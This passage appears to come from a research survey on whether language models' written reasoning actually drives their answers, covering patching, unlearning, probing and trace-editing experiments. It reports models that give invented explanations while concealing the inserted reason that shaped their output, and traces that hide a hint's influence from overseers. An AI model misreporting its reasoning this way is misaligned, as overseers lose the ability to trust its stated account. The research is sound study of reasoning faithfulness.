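Yeo and colleagues use patching to test whether a model's answer and its explanation depend on the same internal states. They study explanations that the model writes after answering, not reasoning traces. Their score, Causal Faithfulness, has the same form as CC-SHAP but uses the effects of patches instead of Shapley values.

They first replace a few words of the question so that the model's answer should change. In one task, the model has to confirm that a sentence defies common sense, and they swap in a sensible sentence. They then restore the activations from the original question at one position and layer at a time, and record how much the probability of the original answer rises, which gives a grid of effects for the answer. They make a second grid for the explanation by averaging over its tokens, and take the cosine similarity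 of the two grids.

An earlier method corrupted the input by adding random noise to the vectors of certain words. Yeo and colleagues found that noise left the model without a clear preference between the two answers, while replacing the words made it favour the other answer. So a patch on a noisy run may simply help the model interpret the question again.

They ran the test on 100 questions from each of three datasets with six versions of Google's Gemma-2 model. Each cell below gives the pre-trained model's score, then the score for the version trained to follow instructions.

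| Model size | CoS-E (common sense) | e-SNLI (entailment) | ComVE (illogical sentences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 0.13, 0.25 | 0.08, 0.11 | −0.06, 0.44 |
| 9 billion | 0.18, 0.39 | 0.26, 0.41 | 0.24, 0.40 |
| 27 billion | 0.34, 0.37 | 0.34, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.51 |

The instruction-trained version scored higher in all nine comparisons, and Yeo and colleagues conclude that this training tends to make explanations more faithful. However, the prompts for the pre-trained models included three worked examples, while those for the instruction-trained models included none, so the prompts may account for some of the difference.

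The patches are interventions, but the final score measures agreement between two sets of effects. An explanation written after the answer cannot have caused it. A high score shows that the answer and the explanation depend on similar states, but this could be because both respond to the replaced words. Yeo and colleagues found that those words had more influence than the words of the chosen answer, especially when the model was explaining.

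### Patching from a run with a trace into one without

Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, looked for the effect of a trace on the answer. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, on 32 short maths problems from the SVAMP dataset. In the clean run, a worked example prompted the model to reason first. In the corrupted run, the model answered straight away. Both runs led up to the words "The answer is", which gave them a matching position.

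A trace has many tokens, so they patched from each one in turn. They took the output of one attention head at one trace token and inserted it just after "The answer is" in the run without a trace. No single head moved the model's output meaningfully towards its output in the run with a trace. They then grouped the trace's tokens by part of speech, picked the three most effective heads for each group, and patched all of these heads together.

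The distance in the table is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares the next-token probabilities with those in the run with a trace. It ranges from 0 for identical probabilities to about 0.69 for completely different ones. The table also gives margin recovery, which applies the restoration formula to the correct answer's lead over its closest rival.

| Source of the inserted activations | Distance from the run with a trace | Margin recovery |
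|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3865 | 0 |
| The same problem's trace | 0.2415 | 0.178 |
| A different problem's trace | 0.2594 | 0.096 |

Random activations did not produce the same improvement, so the effect needs activations from a real trace. But a trace about a different problem achieved 88% of the reduction in distance, even though its numbers were irrelevant. Dura and colleagues interpret this as reusable support for reasoning, but it could also reflect only a shift in the kind of answer the model is likely to give. Only the extra effect of using the same problem's trace is evidence that the answer depended on that trace's content, and even that trace produced modest recovery. The model also got 11 of the 32 problems wrong when it had a trace, so moving closer to that run did not always mean moving closer to the right answer.

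They also set the selected heads' outputs to zero to test whether the heads were necessary. Accuracy with a trace fell from 65.6% to 0%, whereas disabling randomly chosen heads reduced it to 37.5%. On bare sums, disabling the selected heads cut accuracy from 34.4% to 9.4%, while disabling random heads left it unchanged. The selected heads therefore seem to help with arithmetic generally, not only with reasoning in a trace, and Dura and colleagues accept that these heads serve several functions.

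*How does Chain of Thought Think?* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) patched features instead of heads. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks an activation vector into a few features that are easier to interpret. Moving features from a prompt with worked solutions to one without made the correct answer more probable in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, but had no reliable effect in a 70-million-parameter one. The activations were taken at the final token of the input, so the experiment is better evidence about the worked examples in the prompt than about a trace the model had written.

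### Unlearning a step from the weights

A model's weights may still encode the fact stated in a reasoning step after the step is deleted from the trace. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) therefore try to remove the fact from the weights.

Suppose a model answers that a suit of armour can conduct electricity, and its reasoning trace includes the sentence "Metals conduct electricity". The researchers train a copy of the model to make the content words of that sentence less probable, while keeping its output on reasoning steps from other questions close to the original model's. They update only one matrix of weights in each layer's feed-forward network, where earlier research suggests that models store facts. The copy then answers the question without a trace. They repeat this with a fresh copy for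 each sentence in the trace. If training against at least one sentence changes the answer, they count the trace as faithful.

Efficacy measures how much of the step the training removed:

efficacy = (p_before − p_after) / p_before

Here p is the probability of the step, adjusted for its length. If p falls from 0.50 to 0.30, efficacy is 40%. Tutek and colleagues did not aim for 100%, which would probably damage the model's fluency. Average efficacy ranged from 18.7% to 72.1% across models and datasets. To check for side effects, they tested 20 other questions from the same dataset, and 94.8% to 99.5% of answers stayed the same. MMLU scores fell by at most 0.3 points.

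The next table shows how often removing at least one step changed the answer.

| Model | ARC-Challenge | OpenbookQA | Sports | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 39.6% | 44.3% | 29.3% | 30.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.4% | 68.6% | 64.9% | 71.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.0% | 60.0% | 45.3% | 48.2% |
| Phi-3-mini | 39.1% | 46.2% | 54.0% | 22.2% |

Tutek and colleagues regard these rates as a lower bound on faithfulness. Even if a trace was faithful, the answer can stay the same because the unlearning failed or because the model could reach the answer another way. But accidental changes raise the rates. Traces had about five steps each, and a trace counts as faithful if unlearning any one of them changes the answer. If unlearning a step flips 3% of unrelated answers, and the flips are independent, about 14% of traces would count as faithful by accident (1 − 0.97⁵). The true figure could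 be lower, since some of the supposedly unrelated questions relied on the same facts.

Another result supports the interpretation that unlearning affected the model's reasoning. Tutek and colleagues took cases in which the altered model changed its answer both with and without a trace, and had GPT-4o compare the old and new traces. GPT-4o judged that the two traces supported different answers in 67% to 94% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Across 100 examples, participants' ratings of how strongly a step supported the answer correlated only weakly with the step's effect (0.15).

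The test applies only to questions that the model answers the same way with and without a trace. If the model says "yes" directly but "no" after reasoning, the direct answer presumably came from different reasoning, and removing the trace's steps would reveal little about it. Matching answers make it more likely, but not certain, that both came from the same reasoning. The restriction also excludes every question on which writing a trace changed the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* uses the same test and also reports results only for a usable subset of its questions.

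Because the model answers directly both before and after the unlearning, neither answer depends on the written trace. A changed answer shows that the model relied on knowledge that the trace also states. Tutek and colleagues call this parametric faithfulness, and call dependence on the written text contextual faithfulness. A trace can have either without the other. The model might answer from stored knowledge that metals conduct electricity without using the sentence in the trace that states it. In the lookup questions, the answer depends heavily on the written steps, but the facts exist only in the prompt, so there is nothing to unlearn.

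### Probes and the difference between presence and use

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a fact, such as which answer a hint in the question pointed to, from a model's activations. A probe changes nothing in the model, so it can show that information is present but not that the model uses it.

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) added hints to multiple-choice questions and trained probes on three open models, using only cases where the trace did not mention the hint. At the end of the trace, the probes identified the hinted option more than 86% of the time in Qwen-3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. They remained accurate even when the model had not followed the hint, so detecting the hint does not show that it determined the answer. Probe accuracy was high at the start of the trace, close to chance in the middle, and higher again towards the end.

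Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to predict whether a hint would change the model's answer. Before the model had written any of its trace, these probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano did after reading all of it. The labels came from a real intervention, since the researchers compared answers with and without the hint. But the probes may rely on something that only correlates with susceptibility to the hint, such as the model's uncertainty about the question. Testing whether the model uses the information a probe detects requires altering the activations the probe reads and checking whether the answer changes. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* does this by removing shared concepts.

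### Backup pathways, unusual states and cost

A component may matter even if patching it has no effect, because backup pathways may compensate for it. Dura and colleagues got a meaningful effect only when they patched many heads together, and Chen and colleagues found useful information spread well beyond the features that differed most between their two prompts.

Positive results can mislead too, because a patch puts the model in a state it would not normally reach, and its response may not reflect how it ordinarily works. In the lookup example, the lower layers represent Dorp while layer 8 represents Grum. Dura and colleagues likewise take activations from the middle of a trace and insert them at the point where the model is about to answer. As with trace edits, a known target and comparable patches that should have no effect help to detect misleading results.

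These experiments also need the model's weights, so outsiders cannot run them on a model available only through a company's interface. Even with access to the weights, the experiments are slow. Dura and colleagues needed about 30 seconds to patch from one trace token on a single graphics processor, which comes to 49 minutes for a trace of 100 tokens and more than three days for one of 10,000. Yeo and colleagues' method needs a separate pass for every position and layer. Unlearning requires a short training run for every sentence, so Tutek and colleagues used at most 250 questions per dataset.

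The largest model in any of these patching or unlearning experiments had 27 billion parameters. The clearest evidence of reliance on written steps comes from a 4-billion-parameter model looking up invented names. Constructing a counterfactual step with a known target is often harder in mathematics or programming, because changing one line can make the rest of the problem inconsistent.

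## How often agreement measures and causal tests disagree

Several studies have applied an agreement measure and a causal test to the same models and questions. In some cases, the model's reasoning text matches its answer, but editing the text does not change the answer to match. In others, the text clearly affects the answer, but the model later gives a different reason for it.

### Edits with one correct answer

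Somov and colleagues made the most direct comparison, using twelve models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. They switched off the built-in reasoning mode of the Qwen3 models, so their results concern text the models were prompted to write, not the long traces of reasoning models. In each of their four datasets, a rule determines the answer from the text, so every edit implies one correct answer.

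| Dataset | What the model writes first | Final answer | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem (chemistry grading) | True/False rubric | Number of True entries | Flip entries |
| AVeriTeC (fact-checking) | Yes/no answers to sub-questions | Supported or refuted | Flip sub-answers |
| TabFact (statements about tables) | A query that checks the statement | True or false | Swap columns or operators |
| CRUXEval (short Python functions) | Line-by-line record of variables | The function's output | Change a variable's value |

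One function, for example, adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. Given the input 3, the model records the intermediate value 4 and answers 8. The experimenter changes the 4 to a 7, so the record now implies 14. A model that recomputes the answer from the function will still answer 8. If the model's record was already wrong, the experimenter corrects it instead of adding an error.

Three scores summarise the results. The score before the edit is F_ID, the share of answers that match the model's own text. The score after the edit is the share on which the new answer matches the edited text. An item counts towards the joint score only if it passes both checks. The averages over all twelve models are:

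| Dataset | Before the edit | After the edit | Joint score | Before minus joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 18 points |
| AVeriTeC | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 24 points |
| TabFact | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 7 points |
| CRUXEval | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 24 points |

Somov and colleagues emphasise the last column, which they interpret as apparent faithfulness that disappears under intervention. But the joint score can never exceed the score before the edit, and unreliability also creates a gap between them. Suppose a model always uses its rubric but adds up the entries correctly only 63% of the time. If its mistakes on the two attempts are independent, its joint score will be about 0.40, which is 23 points below its score before the edit.

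Comparing the first two columns avoids this problem. After the edit, the score falls by about 6 points on the grading task, 15 on fact-checking and 16 on code, but rises by 19 on TabFact.

The TabFact result probably reflects the quality of the models' queries more than how much the models rely on them. A model that guessed between true and false would match a working query half the time, so an average of 0.29 suggests that many queries were badly formed or would not run. Llama-3.2 3B scored 0.00 in all three columns. Supplying a valid query removes this problem, but the average after the edit is still no better than guessing.

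### Larger models and code

On code, the agreement measure and the causal test give nearly opposite pictures of the Qwen3 family.

| Qwen3 model | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 4B | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| 8B | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 14B | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| 32B | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| 235B | 0.74 | 0.17 |

The largest model has the highest agreement of the twelve models and the lowest score after the edit. Its joint score is 0.16, so only about a fifth of its matching answers also followed the edited record. Somov and colleagues suggest that stronger models work out the output directly from the function, which remains visible. Size alone does not explain the result, since Llama-3.1 70B fell only from 0.60 to 0.47.

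The edit also makes the record conflict with the function, which a competent programmer would notice. But the prompt ends at "Final Answer:", so the model has no room to point out the error. As with other silent repairs, answering 8 in the example does not show that the model ignored the record when it wrote its original answer.

In grading, by contrast, it is hard to get the mark right without counting the rubric items. Models that answered directly were right only 27% of the time on RiceChem, compared with 82% on AVeriTeC. Qwen3-32B's grades matched the rubric about as often after the edit as before (0.86 after, 0.85 before), and Llama-3.1 70B's matched it more often (0.77 after, 0.70 before). The two measures therefore disagree most where the model can easily reach the answer another way.

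### Failed calculation, unclear instructions and training

Somov and colleagues distinguished failed calculation from a bypass by having eight models pass the text to a software tool that applied the rule. The gap between the first score and the joint score shrank to less than 3 points in most combinations of model and dataset. Some small models still had trouble with the rubric, with gaps of 26 points for Gemma-2 2B and 18 for Falcon-3 3B.

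This suggests that failed calculation accounts for part of the gap, but doesn't show how much. In the tool version, a model passes by copying the edited text into the tool call, which prevents both arithmetic errors and answering directly from the question. Somov and colleagues conclude that the gap is largely computational, but attribute the larger models' failures on code to a bypass. Failed calculation also poorly explains a drop after the edit, because an edited rubric is no harder to add up than the original.

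The instructions can also affect the results. In their standard prompt, Somov and colleagues did not tell the models that the text might have been changed, or which source to follow if the text and the question conflicted. They also tried telling the models to treat the text as the ultimate truth, even against common sense. On fact-checking, this raised Qwen3-32B's score after the edit from 0.60 to 0.84, the same as its score before the edit. Much of the original disagreement for that model therefore seems to have come from an ambiguous task. The same instruction made almost no difference to Qwen3-235B on code, and it lowered Qwen3-8B's score on fact-checking from 0.41 to 0.28.

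They also trained two models to prefer responses that followed the edited text over responses that kept the original answer. On grading, Qwen3-8B's joint score rose from 0.52 to 0.73. On fact-checking, its accuracy rose from 0.63 to 0.92 and its agreement before the edit rose from 0.72 to 0.93, but its joint score fell from 0.31 to 0.29. A developer who measured only agreement would have concluded that the training worked equally well on both tasks.

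### Contrary arguments in reasoning models

The RFEval benchmark extends the comparison to reasoning models and free-form traces. Han and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 write a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer to each of 7,186 questions across seven tasks, from code to legal decisions. They inserted the argument at the start of a model's trace and let the model continue. They scored only the items in which the inserted argument and the model's original trace supported different conclusions, about 73% of the total.

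To pass an item, a model must give stance-consistent outputs both with and without the insertion, meaning that each part keeps to the previous conclusion or explains the change. The insertion must also change either the model's answer or the conclusion of its trace. Across twelve open models, 49.7% of the scored outputs failed. Han and colleagues also report how often two of the models were consistent without any insertion.

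| Model and task | Consistent without insertion | Passed the full test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, all tasks | 99% | 73% |
| Qwen3-32B, maths | 100% | 48% |
| Qwen3-32B, code | 96% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, all tasks | 93% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, maths | 88% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, code | 87% | 28% |

Agreement in ordinary use predicted these results poorly. Qwen3-32B was almost perfectly consistent on mathematics but failed more than half of the items once the insertion was included.

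Most failures were inconsistencies that appeared only after the insertion. For Qwen3-32B, these made up 58% of failures, while cases in which the insertion changed neither conclusion made up 39% and inconsistencies in the original output made up 3%. In a typical failure after an insertion, the model silently corrects the flawed argument. Much of what RFEval detects is therefore inconsistency within an altered trace rather than a lack of causal influence. For Magistral-Small and MiMo-RL, however, about 70% or more of failures came from insertions that changed neither conclusion, and Qwen3-8B failed most often because its original output was inconsistent.

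The scoring also penalises some reasonable behaviour. A model that openly identifies the planted error and returns to its original conclusion fails because neither its reasoning nor its answer has changed, even though its output is consistent. This probably lowers scores in mathematics and code, where a capable model can check the argument and find the flaw. In both tasks, insertions that changed nothing were the most common cause of failure.

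Models with similar baseline agreement can score very differently on a causal test. In mathematics, two proprietary models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were consistent 98% and almost 100% of the time without an inserted argument. With one, GPT-5.1 passed 13% of items and Claude passed 87%. Han and colleagues could not write directly into these models' traces, so they supplied the argument as an earlier reply and asked the model to continue. GPT-5.1 often criticised the argument as someone else's work. The difference may therefore reflect how each model treats text attributed to it more than how it uses its own reasoning.

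### Shared concepts and their effect

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* makes the same comparison inside a model, using five models with up to 9 billion parameters and four datasets. It uses a sparse autoencoder to identify the concepts in a model's internal state when the model answers directly and when it answers after a trace. Its agreement scores measure how much the two sets of concepts overlap.

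The causal test removes the shared concepts from the direct-answer run and records the effect on the probability of the model's answer:

Δp = P(answer before removal) − P(answer after removal)

Δp is the drop in probability, so a fall from 0.90 to 0.25 gives a Δp of 0.65. Removing the same number of randomly chosen concepts that the two runs did not share had almost no effect, so the shared concepts mattered.

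The amount of overlap, however, was only weakly related to the size of the effect. The study labelled each item high or low on both measures, relative to its dataset's median. Among items with high overlap, 54% also had a large effect, compared with the 50% expected if the measures were unrelated. This is surprising because greater overlap generally gives the experimenter more concepts to remove, which should by itself produce a larger effect.

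One reason may be that Δp cannot exceed the answer's original probability, so it is small whenever the model gave the answer a low probability to begin with, however important the shared concepts are. The results also depend on the layer. For Llama-3.1-8B on LogiQA, Δp averaged 0.145 across layers but reached 0.350 at layer 25. In some models' early layers, greater overlap was associated with a smaller effect.

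This experiment removes concepts from a run that has no trace, so it does not test whether a trace produced an answer. A large Δp shows that the direct answer depends on concepts that are also active after a trace, but those concepts could be active in both runs simply because both contain the same question.

### Influence that the model does not admit

The opposite disagreement occurs when reasoning affects an answer but the model's explanation leaves it out. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* tests this with 50 requests for lists of five, such as the greatest scientists of the 20th century, for which models almost always name one particular item. The researchers inserted into the trace a reason to omit that item. Some reasons were plausible, like the earlier example about the misuse of Einstein's name. Others were extreme, such as a claim that the model hated humans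 and Einstein was human.

When the list was complete, they asked the model why it had not mentioned the item. An answer counted as an admission only if it gave the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own.

| Model | Named the item without insertion | Named it after extreme reason | Admitted extreme reason | Named it after plausible reason | Admitted plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
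| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 5.1% | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 17.9% | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 1.0% | 13.9% | 14.2% |

The insertions had a large causal effect in every model. On average, the models did not acknowledge the extreme reason in 92% of responses, though the figure for Qwen3-235B was 82%. They often gave another explanation, such as wanting to cover a range of scientific fields. The models, especially Qwen3-235B, acknowledged plausible reasons much more often.

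Some of the low admission rates may partly reflect the study's design. The paper reports 30,000 follow-up answers, which equals the total number of responses with an insertion. That total includes responses that still named the item and so had no omission to explain. If the admission rates count those responses, DeepSeek-R1's rate for plausible reasons could be as high as 63% of actual omissions, not 35%. The same correction would raise its rate for extreme reasons only to about 7%.

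Models may also have treated the trace as confidential. In one admission, the model referred to a private section that the user could not see. In a separate case study, the system prompt told DeepSeek-R1 that its thinking was private. When the researchers moved the extreme reason into the user's message, the model readily explained that it had left out Abraham Lincoln because the user had told it to.

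Anyone with access to the trace can read the inserted reason. The agreement check failed because the model's later explanation does not match the trace that shaped the answer. These results are therefore evidence against relying on a model's later account of its reasoning, and they support the view that text in the trace can influence the answer.

### An earlier comparison of eight tests

Parcalabescu and Frank had already found wide disagreement in their Comparative Consistency Bank, which applied eight tests to eleven open models. The tests included trace edits, the hint test, counterfactual edits and CC-SHAP, which compares the parts of the question that influence the answer with those that influence the explanation. The models included versions of Llama 2 and the much older GPT-2, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

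GPT-2 scored 0% on some tests and 100% on others. A model can get both scores by hardly ever changing its answer when its trace is edited, because an unchanged answer counts against faithfulness in every test except the rewording test, where it counts in favour. The scores would then reflect the model's rigidity rather than separate facts about its reasoning.

### The four possible combinations

An item can pass or fail an agreement check and, independently, a causal test with a known target. The table shows what each combination means for a task such as grading, where a rule connects the text to the answer.

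| | Answer follows the edit | Answer does not follow the edit |
|---|---|---|
| **Text and answer agree** | The text can control the answer, and the model applies the rule correctly. It may still have reached its original answer another way. | The model probably has another route to the answer, or it has corrected the edit. |
| **Text and answer disagree** | The text can control the answer, but a slip or some other influence affected the original one. | The model ignores the text, cannot apply the rule or produces output that the test cannot read. |

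An example from Somov and colleagues belongs in the lower left cell. Qwen3-8B marked four of eight rubric items True but gave a grade of 6. (The paper nevertheless describes this rubric as supporting a 6.) When the researchers replaced it with the correct rubric, which had two True entries, the model gave a 2. An agreement check would have rejected the original output, even though changing the rubric changed the grade.

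The averages in their study are enough to calculate how many items fall into each cell. The percentages below may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Dataset | Passes both | Agreement only | Edit only | Fails both | Measures disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 46% | 18% | 12% | 25% | 30% |
| AVeriTeC | 46% | 24% | 9% | 21% | 33% |
| TabFact | 22% | 7% | 26% | 45% | 34% |
| CRUXEval | 23% | 24% | 8% | 46% | 31% |

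Agreement partly predicts the result of the causal test. On the grading task, answers followed the edit on 72% of items where the original rubric and grade matched, and on 33% where they did not. On code, the figures were 49% and 14%. These differences are larger than one might expect from the earlier argument about two perfect models, because real models often make mistakes and a match helps identify the models that can apply the rule. A match is less informative once a model can apply the rule reliably. Qwen3-32B followed the edited rubric on 88% of the items that had matched and 73% of those that had not.

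The disagreement totals in the last column are similar, at about a third, but they come from different problems. On code, most disagreements are cases where the answers matched but did not follow the edit, while on TabFact most are the reverse. The rate varies far more across individual models than across the averages. It is 59% for Qwen3-235B on code and 0% for Llama-3.2 3B on TabFact, because the Llama model failed both kinds of measure every time.

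The type of edit also affects the rate. When an experimenter replaces a wrong rubric with the right one, a model passes if it gives the correct grade, which it can do while ignoring the rubric. An edit that introduces an error does not have this weakness. Somov and colleagues nevertheless found that most models followed introduced errors more often than corrections. However, the two kinds of edit were tested on different items, because they introduced errors only where the model's own text had been right.

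Scoring choices matter just as much. When Han and colleagues checked consistency between individual steps of the trace instead of treating it as one block, Qwen3-32B's score fell from 73% to 47%, because a longer chain of checks has more places to fail. In the study of shared concepts, splitting the items at the median implies that the measures disagree on roughly 46% of them, but the same split would give about 50% for any two unrelated measures. Disagreement rates from these studies therefore cannot be compared with each other, or averaged to estimate how often agreement misleads an overseer.

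## How often causal tests disagree with one another

A causal test can serve as the standard for judging agreement measures only if other causal tests would give the same result, and often they don't. When researchers have run several tests on the same models and questions, the share of traces that count as faithful has depended heavily on what they changed.

### Editing and patching the same steps

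The lookup questions about invented names allow a direct comparison of edits and patches, because both can insert the same information. At "Step 1: Dorp", the experimenter can change the name to "Grum", or leave the text alone and patch in the activations for "Grum". The target answer is Hask in both cases.

*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* ran both tests on Qwen3-4B. Editing changed the answer to the target in 88.2% of cases, compared with 76.9% for patching at layer 8. The paper also reports that 111 items flipped only under editing and 14 only under patching. If the comparison covered all 851 patched steps, which fits the reported rates, the full breakdown is:

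| | Flips under patching | Does not flip under patching |
|---|---|---|
| **Flips under editing** | 640 | 111 |
| **Does not flip under editing** | 14 | 86 |

The tests disagreed on about 15% of steps, nearly always in the same direction. The gap between the editing and patching rates was 20.2 percentage points on questions with two lookups and 6.6 points on questions with six. The patching rate stayed between 75% and 79%, so the gap must have narrowed mainly because editing became less effective on longer questions.

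The smaller Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar gap. Editing flipped 67.6% of its answers, and patching at the best middle layer flipped 54.8%. On matched items, the difference was 9.9 points. The patching rate fell steeply as questions got longer, while the editing rate stayed 9 to 19 points above it.

The paper concludes that editing overstates faithfulness, especially on easy questions, and recommends treating editing scores as upper bounds. It argues that a model may respond to an edit simply by rereading the altered text. But a model would also use its trace in an ordinary run by rereading it, so this does not make the editing result wrong.

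Part of the gap may instead come from patches that fail. Even patching the fact in the prompt flipped only 83% of answers. If patching cannot flip more than that, this limit accounts for 5.2 points of the 11.4-point gap, and those points are not evidence that the model ignored its steps.

A patch also replaces the name less completely than an edit does. A patch at layer 8 leaves the old name in the lower layers, where later tokens can still attend to it, and it loses part of a name when the two names differ in length. The overall figures are not enough to determine how much of the 20-point gap on easy questions these problems explain.

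### When patching has the larger effect

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in *Schrödinger's CoT*. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as it added three-digit numbers. To add 111 and 435, the model writes 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546. The experimenters might change the second 511 to 611 and check whether the model continues with 641.

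Across five kinds of step in 256 standardised traces, the model wrote the number implied by the edit an average of 39.3% of the time. Even when it only had to copy the final sum from its trace into its answer, it copied the altered number about half the time and otherwise gave the original.

For the middle addition, text edits produced the implied number in 21.1% of cases. Patching the same change into a single middle layer (roughly layers 5 to 19) had a much larger effect, while patches in earlier or later layers mostly left the original number in place. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model detects the inconsistency in its early layers and then relies less on the altered number. A patch in a middle layer would come too late for the model to adjust.

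They tested this explanation by controlling the model's attention, which determines how much it draws on each earlier token. When they forced the model to use attention patterns from 20 ordinary runs on other sums while processing the edited traces, the implied number appeared 73.3% of the time. With patterns recorded from edited runs, it appeared only 14.7% of the time, so fixing the attention did not by itself cause the increase.

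These results suggest that the edit changed how the model used its trace. A researcher who ran only the text edit would have concluded that the model seldom relied on the number, though it probably relies on the number much more in ordinary runs. The strongest evidence comes from one step of a simple task, and Kang and colleagues found a similar but mostly weaker pattern at a few other steps.

They also let the model continue freely after an edit, and classified 60 continuations by hand:

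| What the model did | Share |
|---|---|
| Openly corrected the error | 73.3% |
| Followed the error to a wrong answer | 3.3% |
| Added a step that turned the error into part of a correct calculation | 10.0% |
| Gave the right answer without acknowledging the error | 13.3% |

In one case of the third kind, an edit changed a 100 to a 500, and the model rewrote 252 + 175 as 252 + 500 − 325. Kang and colleagues count the last two rows as justification of an answer the model already had. They caution that an open correction could also be justification, if the model noticed the error only because it already knew the right sum.

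Differences between the traces may explain why editing has the larger effect on lookups and patching has the larger effect on addition. In the addition traces, the original 511 still appears just before the altered 611, and the model can probably do the sum without its trace. In the lookup traces, only the edited step names the intermediate result. GPT-OSS-20B may also be more likely to check its work than a small model filling in a fixed format. Neither study tests these explanations, but together the two studies show that an editing score is not always an upper bound.

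### Traces that never mention the hint

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* compares the hint test with two tests that intervene on the model's reasoning or knowledge. The hint is a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata, or black squares that mark an option. The hint test flagged about 80% or more of the influenced answers as unfaithful for each of three small models, on every dataset and with every hint. For two larger models, the figure was as low as 65% in some settings.

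The researchers then replaced only the flagged traces, each with an ellipsis, and left the hint in the question. Separately, they unlearned the traces' individual steps from the three smaller models. The percentages below combine the paper's counts across datasets and hints.

| Model | Influenced answers flagged by the hint test | Flagged traces where filler changed the answer | Flagged traces where unlearning changed the answer |
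|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 93% | 24% | 26% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 99% | 41% | 76% |
| Llama-3-8B | 99% | 48% | 77% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 90% | 4% | Not tested |
| Qwen3-32B | 88% | 26% | Not tested |

The last two columns include only testable traces. For Llama-3-8B, the researchers could test 273 of 2,503 traces with filler and 122 with unlearning, largely because the model often wrote nothing usable after seeing a hint. Results also varied with the type of hint. With metadata hints, replacing the trace changed only one of Llama-3.3-70B's 659 answers, so the hint was nearly always enough to produce the same answer without the trace.

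The filler and unlearning tests also largely cover different traces. A trace passes the filler test if the answer changes without it, and such traces are usually ineligible for the unlearning test. So we can't treat the two columns as separate measurements of the same thing.

If many flagged traces are merely incomplete, as the paper argues, some other attempt at the same question might include the hint. To check, the researchers sampled 128 traces per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k traces would acknowledge the hint:

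faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of samples that gave the hinted answer, c is the number of those that acknowledged the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 2 of 10 of these samples acknowledge the hint, faithful@1 is 0.20 and faithful@4 is 1 − 70/210, or 0.67.

With the professor hint, Gemma's score was close to 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. With metadata and black squares, the small models' scores mostly changed little as k increased. The paper presents this contrast as evidence that the professor hint influences the reasoning even when a trace omits it. But the score must rise with k if traces sometimes mention the hint. If every trace had a 13% chance of mentioning it, the score at k = 16 would be 0.89. A high score shows that a model can disclose the hint, but this is little help to an overseer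 whose only trace omits it.

### Direct and indirect effects of a hint

The same study separated a hint's direct effect on the answer from its indirect effect through the trace by combining questions and traces from different runs. Let x be the original question and c its trace, let x_h be the question with the hint and c_h the trace written after seeing it, and let p be the probability of the hinted answer. Averaged over questions, the effects are:

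- **Natural direct effect:** p(x_h, c) − p(x, c). The hint is added but the trace stays the same.
- **Natural indirect effect:** p(x, c_h) − p(x, c). The trace changes but the question contains no hint.

Suppose the hinted answer has these probabilities:

| | Original trace | Trace written after the hint |
|---|---|---|
| **Question without the hint** | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| **Question with the hint** | 0.30 | 0.90 |

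The direct effect is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20, and the indirect effect is 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45. The total effect is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. The remaining 0.15 appears only when the hint and the new trace are both present, so the two effects need not add up to the total.

The researchers applied this method to traces that did not mention the hint. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three small models on all three datasets. It was larger than the direct effect on two datasets for Llama-3-8B and smaller on two for Gemma. The direct effect was generally larger for metadata hints, which state the answer, and the indirect effect was generally larger for black-square hints.

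A hint can therefore influence a trace that never mentions it. In one such example, the hint led a model to reinterpret an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to remain clear, which changed the trace's argument to suit the hinted answer.

Qwen3-32B was an exception. With metadata hints, its indirect effect was negative on both datasets, meaning that the new trace made the hinted answer less likely when the question contained no hint, so these traces did not pass on the hint's influence. The paper suggests that traces in reasoning models may sometimes suppress the hinted answer.

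As in other tests that replace a trace, some of the indirect effect may come from the model copying an answer that the new trace states.

### Errors in the automated judge

The study used another language model, gpt-oss-20b, to judge whether a trace acknowledged the hint as an influence. The researchers compared its judgments with their own labels for 100 traces. The two agreed on 80% of the traces, but the model's precision was 36% and its recall 31%. These figures imply that 16 traces acknowledged the hint, and that the model found 5 of them and wrongly flagged 9 others. Answering "no" for every trace would have been right 84% of the time.

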